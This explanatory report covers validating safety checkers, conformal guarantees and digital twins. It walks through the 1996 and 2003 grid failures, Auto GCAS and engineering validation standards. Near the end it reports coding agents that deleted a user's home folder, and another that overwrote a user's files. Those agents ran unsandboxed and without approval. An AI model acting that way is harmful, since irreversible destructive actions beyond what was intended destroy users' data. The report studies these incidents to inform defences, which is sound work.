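At 15 steps per second, the old observations were two thirds of a second out of date. Cao and Bansal suggest that UNISafe underreacted because an old image can still be familiar, so its networks' predictions differed little. UNISafe did well on the forceful throws because the action was unfamiliar. The replays used fixed sequences of actions, so the stalling seen in simulation couldn't occur.

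With only 20 recordings per group, each one counts for five percentage points, so small differences between filters mean little. Searching for the worst case lengthened each check to about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, but this was still within the 67 milliseconds the robot had per step.

### What the guarantee covers

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Over T steps, with a probability of at least 1 − α_cal, the share of such misses is at most

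α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ).

α_traj is the share of steps in a calibration run allowed to exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of runs allowed to break that limit. In the simulated arm test, these were 0.1 and 0.05.

In the proof, a miss occurs when the error exceeds either the cap or the adaptive radius. With these settings and 100 steps, the error exceeds the cap on at most 10 steps in at least 95 percent of runs. The target for the adaptive radius is 20 misses, and the running value αₜ limits how far the count can stray from it. Once αₜ falls to zero, the uncapped radius is infinite, so the error can't exceed it until αₜ rises again. Once αₜ reaches 1, every step counts as a miss, which pushes αₜ back down. αₜ therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05, which allows at most 17 misses beyond the target.

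Over 100 steps, at most 20 + 10 + 17 = 47 steps fall outside the error set, at 95 percent confidence. Over 1,000 steps, the limit falls to 31.7 percent because the 17 extra misses are a smaller share of the run. For runs of 24 steps or fewer, the limit exceeds 100 percent, so there is no guarantee. The looser hardware settings allow 62 misses in 100 steps, at 75 percent confidence.

The real share will often be much lower, but a low average can still include misses at the most important steps. Suppose a car drives normally for 95 steps, enters a slippery zone and crashes at step 100. If the error exceeded the radius only on the last five steps, the miss rate is 5 percent, well within the guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that, in exchange for handling arbitrary changes, adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage only on average over the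 stream of data.

The cap depends on a stronger assumption, that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. A slippery zone missing from those runs also violates it, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to the situation that the car experiment illustrates. An error inside the radius doesn't prove safety, because the filter still evaluates the states in the set with a learned value function. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

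### When the first error is already too late

A method based on observed errors can detect a mistake only after an action has revealed it. The slippery car had room to turn away, and a throw lasts for several control steps, but the cart may have less time. In the earlier braking example, the checker expected the cart to stop within 0.67 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second, but the weaker brakes needed 0.91 metres. If the cart first brakes 0.67 metres from the wall, a crash is already unavoidable by the time the checker can observe the error.

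Accurate predictions before the dangerous action wouldn't have helped, because they were about pushing and coasting. A small error under one action is little evidence that the error under another is small. Starting with a wide error set gives some protection, but only against errors no larger than those in the calibration runs, and the filter may have become less strict by the time the dangerous action comes.

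A monitor can detect some mismatches before the agent acts. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) studied plans that contain both commands and the positions they should produce. A separately trained model predicts each next position, and the monitor measures how far the plan departs from these predictions. The monitor had to distinguish recorded robot movements from sequences in which either the positions or the commands had been altered. The departure was larger for an altered sequence than for an unaltered one 98 percent of the time, while disagreement among the monitor's five networks was larger 83 percent of the time.

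The test favoured the first measure, because changing the positions but not the commands, or the reverse, creates the mismatch that it measures. If the plan and the monitor share a wrong assumption about the brakes, they will match, so Or warns that the absence of an alarm does not mean a plan is safe.

A small trial can sometimes reveal the error in time. The cart could brake briefly in the middle of the track, where a longer stopping distance does no harm, and the checker could correct its model before the cart gets near the wall. This works only if the trial meets the same conditions as the real action and does no damage itself. An agent about to delete a folder with a hidden link to live data can't test the deletion this way, because the data may be gone by the time the checker can compare its prediction with the result.

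## How do engineers validate a digital twin before decisions rest on it?

Before engineers rely on a simulation of a spacecraft or a medical implant, they try to validate it by comparing many of its predictions with real results under the conditions in which they will use it. Validation is especially difficult for a digital twin, a model of one particular real system that keeps taking in that system's data and informs decisions about it.

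### More than a simulation

A digital twin of a jet engine models one particular engine, whereas an ordinary simulation describes every engine of that type. Engineers update the twin with that engine's sensor readings after each flight and use its predictions to plan maintenance. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report by a US expert committee, treats this two-way exchange as the defining feature, in which data from the real system change the model and decisions based on the model change the real system, either automatically or through a person. The cart's checker would be a digital twin if it re-estimated the brakes' strength after every stop and used the new estimate to judge the next push.

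Developers are working on digital twins of aircraft, tumours, hospitals and the Earth's climate. But a National Academies committee repeatedly heard that publicity about digital twins went beyond the evidence that they work, according to its *Summary of Findings, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (2024). The committee also found that developers lacked standards for reporting how well they had tested their models, and that too little attention was paid to how much confidence the outputs deserve. Many twins are custom-built for a single application, so success with one is little evidence that another will work.

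### Three kinds of test

Verification means checking whether a program solves its equations correctly. In the earlier braking example, the cart should stop within 0.67 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second. A program that moves the cart forward in steps of a tenth of a second, using the speed at the start of each step, calculates 0.77 metres. With steps half as long, it calculates 0.72. The error comes from the program's method, and engineers can find it without looking at a real cart.

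To validate a model, engineers check whether it represents the real system well enough for its intended use. If the cart needs 0.91 metres to stop because its brakes are weaker than the model assumes, a program that correctly calculates 0.67 metres from the model passes verification but fails validation.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a result could be and how much each source of uncertainty contributes. The earlier range of 0.5 to 1.0 metres for the cart's stopping distance is an example, and its only source is the unknown strength of the brakes.

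### One validation, step by step

Engineers start with the decision the model will inform. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for manufacturers that use simulations as evidence. In slides on the guidance, the agency's Pras Pathmanathan (2024) warns that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected load.

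For the cart, the question could be whether it will stop before the wall if it brakes now. A crash does far more harm than a false block, so the engineers need a strict limit on how often the twin predicts too short a stopping distance, but they can tolerate more predictions that are too long.

Next they define the domain of use, for example speeds up to 2 metres per second, loads up to 20 kilograms, and dry or damp rails. Good results with an empty cart on dry rails don't validate the model for this whole domain.

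The engineers then compare the model's predictions with measurements that they did not use to build it. Adjusting a model until it fits known data is called calibration, and a good fit can be misleading. Suppose that in every recorded stop, the cart was moving at 1 metre per second and stopped in 0.25 metres. One model assumes that the brakes act immediately and slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second. Another assumes that the brakes act after a tenth of a second and then slow it by 3.33 metres per second every second. Both models fit the records, but from 2 metres per second the first predicts a stopping distance of 1.0 metres and the second predicts 0.8. The engineers could tell the models apart by measuring a few stops from this higher speed, whereas more stops from the original speed would not help.

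The engineers should also set an acceptance limit before they see the results. Suppose the checker keeps 10 centimetres in reserve, and the engineers allow at most one stop in 1,000 to end more than that distance past the predicted point. They make 20 test stops under the hardest conditions in the domain. On average, the cart stops 2 centimetres past the predicted point, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres.

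The model fails even though all 20 stops may well have ended within the reserve. If the errors are normally distributed, about four stops in 1,000 would exceed 10 centimetres. A reserve of just over 11 centimetres would be enough if the measured average and standard deviation were exact. Since they come from only 20 stops, the engineers need about 15 centimetres to be 95 percent confident of meeting the limit. With the same average and standard deviation from 100 stops, they would need about 13. More testing therefore lets the checker block fewer harmless pushes at the same level of safety.

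New brake pads, a heavier load or a software update can make a digital twin's validation results obsolete. Engineers then have to decide which tests to repeat, and keep a record of which version of the model passed each test.

### A validation that missed its target

Pathmanathan gives HeartFlow's software as an example of a medical device that simulates the patient. The software builds a model of a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan and calculates how blood flows through them. From this it estimates fractional flow reserve, which is roughly the blood pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure before it. Doctors otherwise measure this by threading a wire into the artery. A value of 0.80 or less suggests that the narrowing restricts blood flow to the heart.

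In the DeFACTO trial, which James Min and colleagues published in 2012, 252 patients had both the simulation and the measurement. The researchers had decided in advance that the simulation would pass only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its diagnostic accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, was above 70 percent. The measured accuracy was 73 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 67 to 78, so the simulation did not pass.

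A single accuracy figure does not show how much the simulation's two error rates differed. The simulation identified 90 percent of the 137 patients with restricted flow, missing about 14, but it correctly cleared only 54 percent of the other 115, raising about 53 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm from a missed diagnosis compares with the harm from an unnecessary procedure.

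An improved version of the software had to be tested again. In 2014 Bjarne Nørgaard and colleagues reported results for 254 other patients. The software identified 86 percent of those with restricted flow and correctly cleared 79 percent of the rest.

Both trials tested the simulation for diagnosing arteries in their present state. Predicting how blood would flow after a doctor had widened an artery is a different use that needs its own validation, with measurements taken after the procedure. A checker always needs to be validated with measurements taken after actions, because it has to predict an action's effect.

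### How official frameworks match evidence to risk

The main frameworks call for more evidence when a decision depends more heavily on the model and when a mistake would do more harm, rather than setting one accuracy threshold for every model. *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) usually called V&V 40, applies this principle to medical devices. The 2018 edition is still current.

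The FDA's nine-step process builds on V&V 40. A manufacturer states the question, describes the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then chooses the evidence, decides how rigorous each part should be, and explains why the plan would be sufficient. After carrying out the plan, it judges whether the results are good enough and writes a report. The FDA recommends discussing the plan with the agency before testing.

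Pathmanathan uses the number of test samples to illustrate degrees of rigour. A manufacturer might test one sample, several, or enough for a statistically meaningful result, and higher risk calls for more rigour. The evidence can come from a laboratory rather than from patients. The FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024) describes models that predict how much a metal implant heats up during a magnetic resonance scan. Validating these models with clinical data would be very difficult, so manufacturers can use a laboratory test.

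If some results miss their goals, the manufacturer can still argue that the model is adequate. This is reasonable when a missed goal has little bearing on the decision, but it also lets manufacturers excuse poor results. The guidance consists of recommendations, and the FDA states in its summary that it covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, not machine learning. It would therefore not cover most of the world models described in earlier sections.

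ASME (2026) gives a worked example of V&V 40 for a model of the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone. The model simulates a standard fatigue test to find which size of tray is most likely to fail, so engineers know which one to test physically. If the model is wrong, they could test the wrong size, but they still run a physical test. The model therefore has a much smaller role than a world model that approves an agent's actions with no further check.

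NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) covers a wider range of models and has 43 requirements. NASA first wrote it after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Any programme that adopts it can tailor the requirements with formal approval. NASA suggests rating both a model's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision on five-point scales. Influence is "controlling", the highest level, when no test data or other credible model is available. A checker that relies entirely on its world model would be at this level. For such a checker, NASA suggests full compliance with the standard if a wrong decision could cause even a minor injury.

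Project teams have to verify and validate the model, record the acceptance criteria, and report known defects and uncertainties to whoever makes the decision. They also rate the evidence for the model, using a five-level scale for validation.

| Level | Evidence that the model matches reality |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The model's design suits the problem |
| 2 | Some important outputs match data from a similar system |
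| 3 | All important outputs match data from the real system in a representative environment, across much of its operating range |
| 4 | All outputs match data from the real system in its actual environment, across its full operating range |

At levels 2 to 4, engineers can use a more detailed model that has reached the same level instead of measurements. SafePred's forecasts would reach level 1 at best, because its developers did not compare the predicted screens with real ones.

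NASA's standard lets project teams set the levels their models must reach, but requires them to report any shortfall. Teams can comply with the rule on reporting uncertainty by stating clearly that no estimate exists. Decision-makers therefore learn how weak the evidence is, but the standard doesn't stop them from relying on a weak model.

The European Union's legally binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, require a manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence to show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, how sound their data and algorithms are, what training their users need, and whether they suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five criteria. Unlike the FDA's guidance,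 the EU rules deal with assessing an automated decision-maker, but the simulation supplies evidence before approval and doesn't check each manoeuvre on the road.

Some agencies are extending their frameworks to AI models. The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* covers AI used as evidence about drugs. According to a summary by DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, its framework has seven steps and again defines risk by the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. A new handbook for NASA's standard, approved in February 2026, includes guidance on AI models (NASA, 2026).

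### The domain of validation

NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region that encloses all its successful comparisons with the real system. Outside that region, the model may still produce plausible numbers, but nobody has shown that they are right.

The boundary of this region isn't always obvious. Suppose engineers have tested the cart at up to 2 metres per second on dry rails, but only up to 1 metre per second on damp ones. They have tested the full range of each variable, but if they describe the domain as "up to 2 metres per second, dry or damp", they include the most dangerous combination, fast driving on damp rails, which they have never tested. With many variables, most combinations will be untested.

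The standard for a match also affects the size of the domain. NASA requires, at a minimum, that the uncertainty ranges of the prediction and the measurement overlap. If the model predicts a stopping distance of 0.67 ± 0.05 metres and the measured distance is 0.91 ± 0.05 metres, the ranges don't overlap and the model fails. If both uncertainties were 0.15 metres, the same two values would count as a match, although the model would be no more accurate. A numerical limit on the error, chosen for the decision, prevents poor measurements from making a model look better.

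When a project team uses a model outside its domain of validation, NASA requires a warning on the results that states which limit the team exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the results. An engineer can weigh such a warning, but a checker that approves actions automatically needs a fixed rule, such as blocking the action or asking a person whenever any part of the predicted path leaves the domain. The checker has to examine the whole path because an action can start inside the domain and lead outside it.

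### Why an updating twin needs continuing validation

Updating can make a twin more accurate, but each update also changes the model that engineers tested. The real system also wears out, operators replace its sensors, and people start using the twin for new decisions. The National Academies therefore conclude that validation has to continue as long as the twin is in use.

Even a more accurate sensor can make a twin's predictions worse. Suppose the cart's speed sensor reads 10 percent too high. When the cart brakes from 2 metres per second, the sensor reads 2.2, and the cart stops after 0.67 metres. From these readings, the twin calculates a deceleration of 3.63 metres per second squared, although the true figure is 3. While the faulty sensor is in place, the two errors cancel and the twin predicts the stopping distance correctly. With an accurate sensor, the twin predicts 0.55 metres for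 the same stop, which is 12 centimetres too short. The checker could now approve a push that leads to a crash, even though neither the cart nor the model's formula has changed.

Data already used to update a twin can't provide independent evidence that the updated twin is right. Engineers can instead record how well the twin predicts each new measurement before using that measurement in an update, which tracks its accuracy under current conditions. They can also rerun a fixed set of test cases after every update, including rare and dangerous ones, which can reveal that the twin has become worse at something it used to predict well. Neither method shows that an old test case still represents the real system after that system has changed.

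The National Academies warn that the two-way exchange between a twin and its real system can create new instabilities, so testing the model separately from the system it controls may not be enough. Willcox, who chaired the National Academies committee, and Segundo, who directed its study, add in *The role of computational science in digital twins* (2024) that some uses require validation to keep pace with real-time updates, which is not yet computationally feasible. Until it is, developers can run a smaller set of tests after each update or allow only small changes between full validations. Run-time warning signals, like those in the previous section, can also show when a new validation is due.

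### Why past data say little about untried actions

Machine learning developers usually set aside some of their data and test the finished model on it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Breakouts 4 & 5* (2021), a report from a workshop on digital twins, points out that this test assumes the data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use, and that they often don't. An agent can break the assumption by acting differently from the people who produced the data.

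Suppose the cart's human operators drove at 2 metres per second on dry days and at 1 metre per second on damp days, but nobody recorded the weather. On dry rails, the brakes slow the cart by 3 metres per second every second, so it stopped after 0.67 metres. On damp rails, they slow it by only 1.5, so it stopped after 0.33 metres. A simple formula fits every record:

stopping distance = speed / 3.

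If the engineers set aside half the records and test the formula on them, they find no error. Testing it on a million more stops by the same operators would give the same result. But when an agent drives the cart at 2 metres per second on a damp day, the formula predicts a stopping distance of 0.67 metres, and the cart needs 1.33 metres.

The problem arose because the operators slowed down in response to something that the data do not contain. The records therefore show how far the cart travels when a careful person chooses the speed, but the checker must predict how far it travels when the agent chooses it. A check of the domain of validation would not detect this problem either, because both the speed and the predicted distance lie within the range of past data.

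The records already contain few dangerous cases because careful operators avoid them. Infrequent measurements can also miss critical events, as Willcox and Segundo note, so even fewer are recorded.

Engineers who know how a system works can catch some of these mistakes. With constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so they would doubt a formula that only doubles the distance when the speed doubles. Willcox and Segundo recommend putting a mathematical model at the centre of a twin when it has to predict far beyond its data, and relying more on the data when decisions stay within familiar conditions. A mathematical model can still leave out dampness, but if it couldn't fit both sets of stops with one braking strength, engineers would have a reason to look for a missing variable.

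The most direct remedy is to run experiments that break the operators' habits. Driving at 2 metres per second on both dry and damp days, with plenty of free track ahead, would quickly disprove the formula. Choosing speeds at random within a safe range would separate the effect of speed from the effect of weather, even if nobody knew that the weather mattered. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* similarly argues that developers should validate learned world models for their intended use before anyone trusts them, and measure how safely a system behaves at the limits of what its model can reliably represent.

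Engineers may have to test dangerous or irreversible actions on a scale model, a copy of the system or an isolated component. They then have to show that the substitute behaves like the original in the respects that matter. A checker that blocks unfamiliar actions also prevents the agent from collecting data about them, so the validated domain can grow only if someone tests those actions deliberately.

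## What happened when real operations relied on imperfect simulations?

Grid operators use simulations to decide how much electricity each major line can safely carry, because they can't cause a large power failure to see how the grid would respond. On 10 August 1996, the western North American grid broke into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power. When engineers simulated the same sequence of faults with the model they had been using to set those limits, the simulated grid did not collapse.

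### The western power failure of 1996

*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructed the outage for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest. At 15:42 a heavily loaded line sagged too close to a tree and shut down. About five minutes later two smaller lines failed, and 13 generating units at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to shut down because their protection equipment malfunctioned. Power started to swing back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the McNary failures began, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

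Engineers describe such swings by their damping. Positive damping means that each swing is smaller than the one before, and negative damping means that it is larger. For small values of the damping ratio ζ, the size changes from one swing to the next by a factor of about

exp(−2πζ).

In a discussion printed with the paper, Kip Morison and colleagues at Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping at 8.1 percent, which would make each swing about 40 percent smaller than the last, but the recordings were very different. The table also includes the model that Kosterev and colleagues built afterwards.

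| Stage | Recorded damping | Recorded change per swing | Damping in the repaired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0% | None | 0% |
| Other plants raise their output | −2.66% | 18% larger | −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | −7.62% | 61% larger | −6.35% |

The simulation started from an accurate picture of the power flows, so the error lay in how it modeled the grid's response. It represented the long direct-current line to Los Angeles too simply to show that the line's controls would amplify the swings. It left out the automatic system that replaced McNary's lost output with power from plants further away, which put more strain on the lines. In the model, large steam plants quickly raised their output when the grid's frequency fell. In reality, many didn't, and the simulated dip in frequency was only 60 percent of the real one. The model also treated customers' demand as a simple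 electrical load, although much of the demand on that hot Saturday probably came from motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

The repaired model fits the recordings well, but its builders adjusted it to fit them. A different model can reproduce the same failure and lead engineers to different repairs. Morison and colleagues reproduced the growing swings with a different set of changes and without modelling the motors. They concluded that the direct-current line and the automatic system were not the fundamental cause, and that adjusting the controls at only three plants in southern California would have kept the grid stable. Kosterev and colleagues replied that a load model chosen to fit one event may fail in other conditions. Their own simulations pointed to other remedies, such as more equipment to support the voltage.

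John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, who had worked on an earlier programme to improve the models, wrote that the programme had reported nearly all of the errors years before. Kosterev and colleagues answered that the recommendations "were approved, but not implemented". By Hauer's figures, measured damping on the day fell from 8.4 percent in the morning to 3.5 percent just after the 15:42 line failure. Operators with a live display of damping could have seen that the grid was becoming less stable, whatever the model predicted.

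After the failure, operators cut the limit on the lines between Oregon and California from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts, according to *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a report from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes grid reliability rules. They could restore the old limit only after engineers had validated the model. The western grid's coordinating council also ordered tests of every generator larger than 10 megawatts. The engineers who visited the plants found, among other things, that the model included stabilising equipment that was out of service. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) adds that plants had to update their test results every five years.

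Even so, part of the error persisted. NERC reports that in the early 2000s, the western model predicted smaller dips in frequency than operators observed. Tests in 2001 showed that many steam and gas plants in the south didn't respond to such dips at all, or responded and then quickly withdrew the extra power.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. An important simulation was out of service for most of that afternoon, partly because it had the wrong information about which power lines were working.

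The regional operator, MISO, oversaw the grid of FirstEnergy, the power company serving Cleveland and Akron. MISO used a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltages and power flows across it. A second program then simulated the loss of more lines or plants to check whether the grid could withstand it. MISO couldn't run this check without a good result from the estimator.

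| Time | What kept the estimator from working | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15–13:00 | The model treated a disconnected line in MISO's region as connected | Wrong state |
| 13:07–14:40 | An analyst had turned off the automatic five-minute runs to fix the first problem, forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch | Human |
| 14:40–15:29 | The model treated another disconnected line, Stuart–Atlanta, as connected | Wrong state, which an operator mistakenly confirmed at 15:09 |
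| 15:29–15:41 | Staff checked the line with a neighbouring operator, corrected its status and ran both programs again | Repair |

For almost an hour before the Stuart–Atlanta line failed at 14:02, the corrected model could have produced results, but it did not run, only because of the forgotten setting. During that time, at 13:31, FirstEnergy lost a large generating unit. Both line statuses were wrong because nobody had set up an automatic data link for either line.

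With the wrong status for the Stuart–Atlanta line, the model differed so much from the measurements that the estimator couldn't find a solution. Getting no result is better than getting a false assurance that the grid is safe, but it protects the grid only if operators have a cautious rule for periods without a result. The line's failure mattered because it disabled the check, though the failure itself had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's grid.

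FirstEnergy's alarm software failed much less visibly. It stopped shortly after 14:14, and the control room staff didn't realise for more than an hour. With no alarms, they believed their grid was in good order and discounted phone calls that suggested otherwise. Meanwhile, lines were touching trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. FirstEnergy didn't routinely simulate the effects of further losses, and didn't that afternoon.

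Investigators later ran the missing simulations and found that after FirstEnergy lost a major line at 15:05, a single further failure could have overloaded other lines beyond their emergency limits. By about 15:46 the only remaining remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. A working estimator could therefore have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but someone would still have had to act on it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to people's decisions, actions and failures to act, not to "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor.

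MISO has since finished developing its estimator. According to FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid*, the new version also monitors neighbouring areas, where the Stuart–Atlanta line was.

### How testing the models became compulsory

After the 2003 blackout, engineers spent thousands of hours building a model of the grid as it was beforehand. In doing so, they found another error in the existing models, which underestimated the demand for the reactive power that grids need to keep up their voltage. Investigators recommended that regional councils compare their models with the grid's real behaviour, and NERC, in its own recommendation, gave them a year to begin. But in 2010 NERC wrote that the industry still didn't routinely validate its models.

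National rules followed in 2014. NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-033-1* required each planning coordinator, the organisation that plans part of the grid, to have a documented validation process. Rohret explains in *MOD-026-1 vs. MOD-026-2* that another standard, MOD-026-1, took effect that July and covered models of generators' voltage controls.

By then the grid was changing again, with more solar farms, wind farms and batteries connecting through inverters, electronic devices that can react within milliseconds. In a presentation, Texas RE (2025), which monitors grid reliability in Texas, reported that planning models could not reproduce how such plants behaved in real disturbances, and that this had led to unexpected outages.

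In February 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved stricter versions of both standards. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) requires planning coordinators to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, in steady operation and during a disturbance. The order exempts owners of some older plants from supplying the most detailed type of model if the manufacturer no longer supports it. Grid operators objected, but FERC accepted NERC's argument that the stress tests needed to build such a model could endanger the grid.

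### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety filter for a human pilot, has a much better record. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, speed and performance, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). It locks the pilot's controls during the manoeuvre and returns them once the aircraft is clear of the ground (Space Daily, *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*).

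Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which didn't help a pilot who had passed out. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that these systems also often warned too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate didn't improve.

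The designers gave avoiding unwanted interventions a higher priority than recovery, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. They used a recovery system that pilots activate by hand to help develop their criteria for an unwanted intervention.

A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off. An aircraft that dives at speed v and angle θ, and then curves upwards with acceleration a, loses this much height before it is level:

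v²(1 − cos θ) / a.

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, and can curve upwards at 40 metres per second squared. It needs about 209 metres of height to level out. If it first takes a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 metres, for a total of 334. If the real acceleration is 10 percent lower than the model assumes, it needs 23 metres more. An error in the map or the measured altitude can reduce the available height by the full size of the error. Engineers can add a margin to cover these errors, but each extra 100 metres makes the system take over 0.8 seconds earlier, when an alert pilot might still be planning to pull up.

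Waiting also avoids the very hard problem of predicting, early in a dive, whether the pilot intends to pull out. By the last moment when recovery is still possible, the pilot's intention hardly matters, because a pilot who was going to act would normally have done so already.

In development tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative and independent, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2 percent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also states that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. The Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s by 2016, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

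The system can't be installed on aircraft without compatible digital computers, and it protects only against hitting the ground. Its map can lack a new tower, and pulling straight up may not clear the end of a narrow canyon. The rescues don't show how often the system takes over unnecessarily in service.

### An agent that deleted a home folder

In July 2026 Matt Shumer, the chief executive of OthersideAI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in the home folder of his Mac. He had been running it as a coding agent in a highly autonomous mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, one of the agent's sub-agents got the value of $HOME wrong during a cleanup and ran a command that deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation.

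This fits the explanation from OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, described at the start, that the model deletes the real home folder instead of a temporary one. The agent knew what the delete command does but was wrong about which folder it would delete.

No checker was present in the reported deletions by this model. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, found that they all happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, and that none happened where the agent needed approval for its commands. According to Sottiaux's statement, as reproduced by Willison, OpenAI's optional automatic review was usually off in these cases. The database labels the program that deleted Shumer's files a "review sub-agent", but it carried out the deletion itself. The lack of reports from protected sessions is encouraging but doesn't prove that the protections always work, because there were few reports and nobody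 has published how many sessions ran in each mode.

A checker could have stopped this command without a sophisticated world model. According to the database, the command contained the full path of Shumer's home folder, so a rule against deleting that folder would have been enough. But a checker that accepted the agent's belief that the folder was temporary could have approved the deletion, so it would have needed to look up the folder independently.

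The agent could have noticed the mistake by displaying the path and listing the folder's contents before deleting anything, and Shumer could have noticed it if the software had asked him first. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already warned of such risks. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company later published a possible cause and a step to reduce the danger.

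Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, had made a similar error a year earlier. It tried to create a folder, didn't notice that the command had failed, and began moving a user's files into the folder that didn't exist. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. Checking the disk after the first command would have revealed the problem.

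### Which errors mattered and which margins helped

| Case | Error in the model | Kind of error | Margin or fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 power failure | How the grid responds to lost lines and plants | Dynamics | Limits set with the faulty model, and an emergency separation scheme that was out of service |
| 2003 blackout | Which lines were connected | State | Some spare capacity and time, which nobody used |
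| Auto GCAS | Possible errors in position, terrain and aircraft response | Both | Enough height for a tested recovery |
| GPT-5.6 deletion | Which folder $HOME referred to | State | None |

The errors in the state were much easier to correct than the errors in the dynamics. One phone call settled whether the Stuart–Atlanta line was connected, and one command would have displayed the path of Shumer's home folder. But in both cases, the person or program involved treated the wrong answer as certain and so had little reason to check. Correcting the simulated dynamics of the western grid took detailed new models and years of tests at power plants, and engineers still disagreed about which changes mattered most.

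A margin's value also depends on how engineers chose it. Before August 1996, the western grid's limits left room for failures as the model predicted them, so an error in the model also made the margin wrong. The cut to 3,200 megawatts was a crude form of constraint tightening that left room for errors in the model itself. The separation scheme would have split the grid in a controlled way after the Oregon–California lines disconnected. Kosterev and colleagues say its absence made the failure much more damaging. Auto GCAS had both a margin and a working fallback, and its developers had tested them together in flight.

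## Which of these methods carry over to AI agents that act through software?

Auto GCAS works because engineers can measure an aircraft's height and keep some of it in reserve. An agent that deletes files or sends email has no obvious reserve like this. Much of robust control still carries over to such agents, but mainly for actions that somebody can undo.

### Tube MPC, part by part

Tube MPC relies on a measure of distance, a bounded set of disturbances, feedback that corrects errors, and a safe state to return to. The table lists the nearest equivalent of each for three kinds of software action.

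| | Cart | Files | Messages | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Centimetres to the wall | Which files changed, and how many | None | Money left in the budget |
| Disturbances | At most 0.1 per step | Every possible answer to the open questions about the machine | How recipients react, with no known limit | Fees, taxes and price changes |
| Correction | A push the other way | Undo, if something saved the old version | A follow-up message | A refund or cancellation |
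| Safe state | Standing short of the wall | A snapshot (a saved earlier state) | An unsent draft | Money not yet committed |

Constraint tightening carries over most directly to spending. Suppose an agent has spent $320 of a $500 budget, and taxes and fees can add up to 20 percent to any quoted price. A purchase quoted at $150 costs at most $180, which just fits. One quoted at $160 could cost $192, so the checker blocks it. The method fails if the purchase turns out to be a monthly subscription, because the 20 percent margin doesn't cover renewals.

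Commands have no comparable measure of distance. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". On Unix-like systems, that character also stands for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. A backslash before the character would have prevented this. The multiplier L in the earlier growth formula limits how much a small difference can grow in one step, but there is no useful limit for commands. A checker can compare effects instead, for example by counting the changed files outside the project. That count is still only a rough guide, because losing 7,000 temporary files matters less than losing one thesis.

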